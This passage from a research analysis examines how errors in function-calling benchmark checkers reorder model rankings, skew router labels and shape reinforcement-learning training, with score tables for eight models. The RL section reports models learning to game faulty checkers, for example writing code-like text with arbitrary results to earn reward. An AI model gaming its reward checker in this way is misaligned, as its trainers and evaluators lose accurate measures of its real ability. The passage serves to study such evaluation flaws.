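The order therefore stays the same as long as r + w is below 1, but chance can reverse it more easily when the gap is narrower. On 500 requests, the 10-point gap is about 4.5 times its standard error, while the 5-point gap is only about 1.6 times its standard error. Five points is also less than the standard deviation between repeated runs of LiveMCPBench.

B can score higher than a more accurate model A if the checker rejects a larger share of A's correct calls. For example, if A's true accuracy is 90%, B's is 80%, and the checker rejects 10% of B's correct calls, B ranks first once the checker rejects more than 20% of A's. If B's true accuracy were 88%, rejecting just over 12% of A's correct calls would be enough. Closely matched models can therefore swap places because of a small difference in how they write their calls.

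A bias that treats all models alike on each dataset can still reverse a ranking that pools several datasets. Suppose the checker rejects 3% of correct calls on one dataset and 80% on another of the same size, roughly its rates for GPT-5.3-chat on BFCL and xLAM:

| Model | True accuracy, first dataset | True accuracy, second dataset | True average | Measured average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 70% | 90% | 80.0% | 43.0% |
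| D | 80% | 75% | 77.5% | 46.3% |

The checker rejects most correct answers from either model on the second dataset, so that dataset now adds little to their overall scores. C loses its lead because it did best there.

The way items are weighted can reverse the ranking of two models on BFCL, even when the checker makes no errors. *What Does an Evaluation License?* (2026) recalculated results for two models on 3,399 BFCL items. Claude Haiku 4.5 leads GPT-4.1-mini by 81.1% to 79.7% when every item counts equally, but GPT-4.1-mini leads by 77.6% to 76.9% when each of the ten groups of items counts equally.

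### Evidence from function calling

The comparison of BFCL's checker with the repaired one covers only GPT-5.3-chat, so it can't show a change of rank. Agarwal and colleagues scored seven other models on the same datasets with the repaired checker, and scoring those answers with BFCL's checker as well would show whether the models' ranking changes. No published study seems to have ranked several models under both checkers.

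Two experiments give indirect evidence that model rankings can change. In the experiments by Chen, Chen and Kong, Llama-3.1-70B overtook the smaller Llama model once the prompt named the expected JSON key. In Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor's test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from eighth of nine models to second when the requests were reworded. The evidence is indirect because both experiments changed the models' inputs, and therefore their answers. Claude may have risen simply because it handles paraphrases better than the other models.

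*CAREFUL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for the side effects of function calls, kept the runs of twelve models fixed and changed the scoring rules. One rule detects whether a model asked the user a question before acting. Haiku and Qwen3-8B often add a closing sentence after a question, so a detector that read only the last sentence of each reply missed many of their questions. The size of this bias depended on the model. Haiku's count fell by 89%, from 143 turns to 16, while Qwen3-8B's fell by 63%, from 260 to 96.

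A second rule sets which functions count as destructive, such as `echo`, which can write to a file. Every model's count of unwanted calls changed with this rule, but the rankings did not. Haiku's count ranged from 70 to 201 and Qwen3-8B's from 97 to 256, and Haiku's was lower each time. Neither rule compares a call with a reference answer, so the results show how scoring rules can affect rankings but not how often AST matching does.

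### Evidence from other benchmarks

Studies outside function calling have found that model rankings can change greatly when the same answers are scored differently. *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (2026) scored twelve models on 406 questions about Indian financial regulation, first with a strict rule and then with an LLM judge. Only one model kept its rank. The correlation between the two rankings was −0.27, on a scale from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. With twelve models, that is compatible with no relationship between the rankings.

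DeepSeek-R1-Distill came last under the strict rule, at 75.1%, but tied for first, at 98.0%, when an answer needed to satisfy only one of the two checkers. The judge accepted at most 385 answers from any model, so at least 13 of the 398 DeepSeek answers that satisfied either checker had passed the strict rule and failed the judge. The higher score therefore doesn't make the judge the better checker.

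*Same Outputs, Different Scores* (2026), an audit of multiple-choice benchmarks with images, found that a scoring rule can affect some types of model and not others. Thirteen scoring programs for one benchmark share a parser, but eleven take the last matching letter in a reply and two take the first. The choice made no difference for the models the programs were built for, but it changed a reasoning model's accuracy by 9.5 points, probably because reasoning models mention several options before choosing one.

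Rules for combining results can matter as much as rules for scoring individual answers. *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (2026) compared eight coding agents on two benchmarks that measure how much an agent speeds up software. When the first benchmark's scoring rule was applied to both, the order of 6 of the 28 pairs of agents differed between the benchmarks. When the second's rule was applied to both, the order of 11 pairs differed, and one agent's rank differed by five places.

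Wrong reference answers can also reorder models. Jin and Zhu (2026), in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, corrected 100 items from BIRD, a benchmark for turning questions into database queries, and re-evaluated 16 agents. Ranks changed by up to nine places in either direction. CHESS, for example, rose from seventh place to first as its score went from 62% to 81%. The correlation between the agents' rankings on the original and corrected items was only 0.32. An unusual sample doesn't explain the change, because rankings on the original 100 items had a correlation of 0.85 with rankings on the full set of 1,534.

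*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) reports a much broader audit, in which an AI agent checked 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks for faults. The agent flagged major faults in 20.6% of the agentic and tool-use tasks. Removing the flagged tasks changed model rankings and raised average performance by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2, two benchmarks for agents that write code or use a command line. Some of the rise could come from removing hard tasks that were not faulty. On Terminal-Bench 2, 58% of the findings from an earlier version of the audit closely matched faults that the maintainers had fixed independently. The share of correct findings could be higher, because the maintainers' list was incomplete.

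These two studies cover benchmark faults in general. Jin and Zhu changed questions and references, and the audit counted unclear instructions and broken software along with unfair tests. Neither shows how often a checker's matching rules alone change a ranking.

### Eight models under the repaired checker

Repairing the checker brought GPT-5.3-chat's scores closer together on most datasets, but large differences remain between other models. The table gives their accuracy on all of Glaive and on Agarwal and colleagues' test items, ordered from the largest group to the smallest. It includes FunReason-MT, a set of synthetic multi-turn conversations with a median of 32 functions to choose from.

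| Model | Glaive | xLAM | FunReason-MT | Hermes | BFCL multi-turn | BFCL live | BFCL single-turn | CONFETTI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-chat | 88.5% | 82.1% | 57.4% | 88.1% | 62.0% | 79.1% | 96.0% | 38.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.5% | 78.9% | 59.9% | 88.8% | 77.3% | 77.7% | 96.0% | 32.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 88.0% | 77.6% | 55.9% | 88.6% | 60.7% | 76.3% | 93.0% | 34.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 83.9% | 76.1% | 59.7% | 85.7% | 64.7% | 74.1% | 90.0% | 34.6% |
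| GPT-5.4-nano | 85.5% | 76.1% | 50.6% | 86.5% | 65.3% | 76.3% | 90.0% | 34.6% |
| GPT-5-nano | 87.0% | 75.3% | 44.2% | 87.7% | 58.0% | 76.3% | 87.0% | 32.7% |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 86.3% | 65.3% | 58.3% | 86.1% | 39.3% | 73.4% | 86.0% | 48.1% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 86.9% | 39.0% | 11.8% | 79.7% | 68.0% | 63.3% | 89.0% | 38.5% |

A state-based checker scores the BFCL multi-turn column, and the repaired AST checker scores the rest. For FunReason-MT, the AST checker compares each call with the reference call in the same position.

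Some smaller differences may come from response style. GPT-5-mini beats the cheaper GPT-5-nano on FunReason-MT but trails it by 3 points on Glaive. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that GPT-5-nano follows tool-calling instructions more directly, while GPT-5-mini paraphrases arguments or adds explanations. If the paraphrases are acceptable, part of the Glaive gap is checker bias.

The newer GPT-6-Sol also scores lower than GPT-5.3-chat, with 71.8% against 75.6% on the non-Glaive test items. This may be because the repaired checker suits GPT-5.3-chat's answers best, because GPT-6-Sol is worse at these tasks, or because GPT-5.3-chat has memorized more of the public datasets.

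### The case of Kimi-K2.5

The largest unexplained difference involves Kimi-K2.5, a trillion-parameter model from Moonshot AI. It ranks fifth of eight on Glaive and second on BFCL's multi-turn tasks, but far below every other model on xLAM and FunReason-MT. Those two datasets make up 87% of the test items, so Kimi's overall score is 36.4%, compared with 64.9% for the next-lowest model. If each of the seven test groups counted equally, Kimi would average about 56% and still come last, but by fewer than 10 points.

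Lack of ability could explain some of this, especially on FunReason-MT, where the model has many functions to choose from. But Kimi also fails many requests that weaker models answer correctly. All eight models answered 2,619 of the 9,746 test queries correctly, and exactly seven answered another 2,506 correctly. Kimi answered about 3,547 correctly in total, so it could have been right on at most 928 of those 2,506. That leaves at least 1,578 queries, or 16% of the test set, that only Kimi failed. Probably not all of these were too difficult for Kimi, since GPT-5-nano and the small Qwen-3.5-9B answered every one correctly.

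Another possible explanation is that Kimi might make one call and wait for the result before making the next, which would fail on FunReason-MT because the reference often contains several calls in a fixed order. But Kimi can make several calls at once. It failed only 11 of the 100 BFCL single-turn test items, and 40 of those 100 need more than one call.

Kimi might instead write out default values that the xLAM references omit, which the repairs by Agarwal and colleagues don't seem to cover. If Kimi does this often, the checker may be rejecting calls that have the intended effect. The cause would then be both Kimi's style and the checker's remaining bias, since the style loses points only if the checker rejects it.

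The API, the service the researchers used to reach the model, could also be responsible for Kimi's deficit on xLAM. On BFCL's multi-turn tasks, Kimi's API didn't enforce the test software's rule that every reply must contain a tool call, and Kimi ended 97% of its turns with ordinary text. This may have helped Kimi avoid extra calls that could spoil a finished task, but text without a call would fail on a dataset that scores a single reply. Kimi also lost 66 of the 1,490 multi-turn records to API errors. A similar 4% loss on xLAM would explain little of the deficit there.

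Several tests would help separate these causes:

| Test | Result that would be informative |
|---|---|
| Count the rejected xLAM answers that contain no call | A high count would point to the API, the parser or a tendency to reply in text. |
| Send the same requests to another provider of the same model | Much higher accuracy would point to the first provider's API or settings. |
| Remove arguments that equal a documented default, then rescore | A large gain would point to added defaults that the checker wrongly rejects. |
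| On FunReason-MT, compare only the first call with the first reference call | Many matches would suggest that Kimi works one step at a time. |
| Have people judge rejected calls without seeing the verdict | Acceptable calls would show remaining checker bias, and wrong ones would point to the model. |

If the researchers saved the raw replies, only the second test needs new output from the model. The best place to start is with the queries that only Kimi failed, because the checker accepted the other seven models' answers to each of them, which shows that it can accept a correct answer.

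### Checker errors in a router's training labels

A checker's errors can also affect which model a developer's software uses. Agarwal and colleagues trained their router on the repaired checker's verdicts, with eight labels for each of 77,891 requests, so the router learns to predict which answers the checker will accept. If the checker wrongly rejects Kimi's calls to a certain kind of function, the router learns to send those requests to another model, even if it costs more.

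The router can also decline to choose a model when it expects all eight to fail. Such requests, which the researchers call impossible, make up 14.3% of the test set. Some may be impossible only because of a fault in the scoring. In 98 of BFCL's long multi-turn records, for example, every model failed before its first call because the test software tried to create files that already existed. Those records still count as impossible, so the router gets credit for declining them.

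Testing the router with the same checker can't reveal the checker's errors, because they affect the test labels in the same way as the training labels. Collecting more answers doesn't help either. The researchers tried running each model 20 times per request and training on the share of accepted answers. This makes the labels less sensitive to chance, but a checker that always rejects a certain date format would reject it all 20 times.

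### Checker errors in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a checker's errors can change the model itself. The model tries each request several times, the checker rewards each attempt, and training makes the rewarded kinds of answer more likely. A common method called GRPO gives attempt i the weight

Aᵢ = (rewardᵢ − mean reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose a model makes four attempts at the earlier request for a ranking of players. One is correct and includes `page=0`, one is correct but omits it, and two are wrong. A checker that requires `page=0` gives rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. The weights are +1.73 for the first attempt and −0.58 for each of the others, so training discourages the second correct call as strongly as the wrong ones, and the model learns to write out the default.

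That habit is harmless, but training might also teach harmful ones. A model can avoid the BFCL checker's error on the type "object" by leaving the argument out, so it could learn to drop useful details wherever the reference allows it.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested how systematic false rejections affect training in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, using two small models and arithmetic problems. Their checker rejected correct answers that contained a common marker for displayed formulas. The models first stopped using the marker, then improved almost as usual and reached a similar final accuracy. In a more extreme test, the checker rejected every answer in English. The Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese, and the OLMo model learned to insert repetitive English words that made the language detector misclassify its answers.

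False acceptances harmed training more than false rejections did. When the checker accepted any answer containing the word "python", the models wrote code-like text with arbitrary results, and their true accuracy fell to nearly zero. A repair that reduces false rejections by accepting more wrong calls could therefore make a checker worse for training.

False rejections can still do lasting harm. *TinyV* (2025) studied those that occur naturally when a rule-based checker scores mathematics. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that the trained model's final score was 51.82 with the ordinary checker and 54.46 when a small language model reviewed the checker's rejections. Egashira and colleagues' result probably differs because their models could avoid rejection by changing one habit. Natural errors are more varied, and a model can't always avoid them.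 In function calling, for instance, it can learn to write `page=0`, but it can't predict the order in which an annotator listed two search keywords.

Gupta and Joshi found no training studies of checker errors in agentic tasks, so the size of their effect on function-calling training is unknown. Researchers have already tried to reduce these errors when training function-calling models. *STAR* (2026) gives full reward to equivalent values, such as "a4" for "A4", and partial reward to a call that omits a less important argument. *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration* (2026) standardises nested values and numbers written as text before comparing them. This removed 23.5% of what the paper calls false positives, which seem to be mismatches between equivalent calls.

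Partial credit doesn't necessarily weaken the incentive to copy the reference. *SFT or RL for Tool-Calling Agents?* (2026) awards 0.2 for a valid format, 0.3 for the right function and 0.5 for the arguments. A correct call with one of its two arguments wrongly rejected would get 0.75 instead of 0. But if three attempts get 0.75 and the fourth gets 1 for matching the reference's wording, GRPO's formula again gives them weights of −0.58 and +1.73, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the effect of the smaller difference in reward.

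The same study also measures the trained model's accuracy with its reward function. A model that had only learned to write calls as the checker expects would therefore seem to have improved at choosing functions and values. Using an independent checker to score its answers from before and after training would help show whether those choices had improved.
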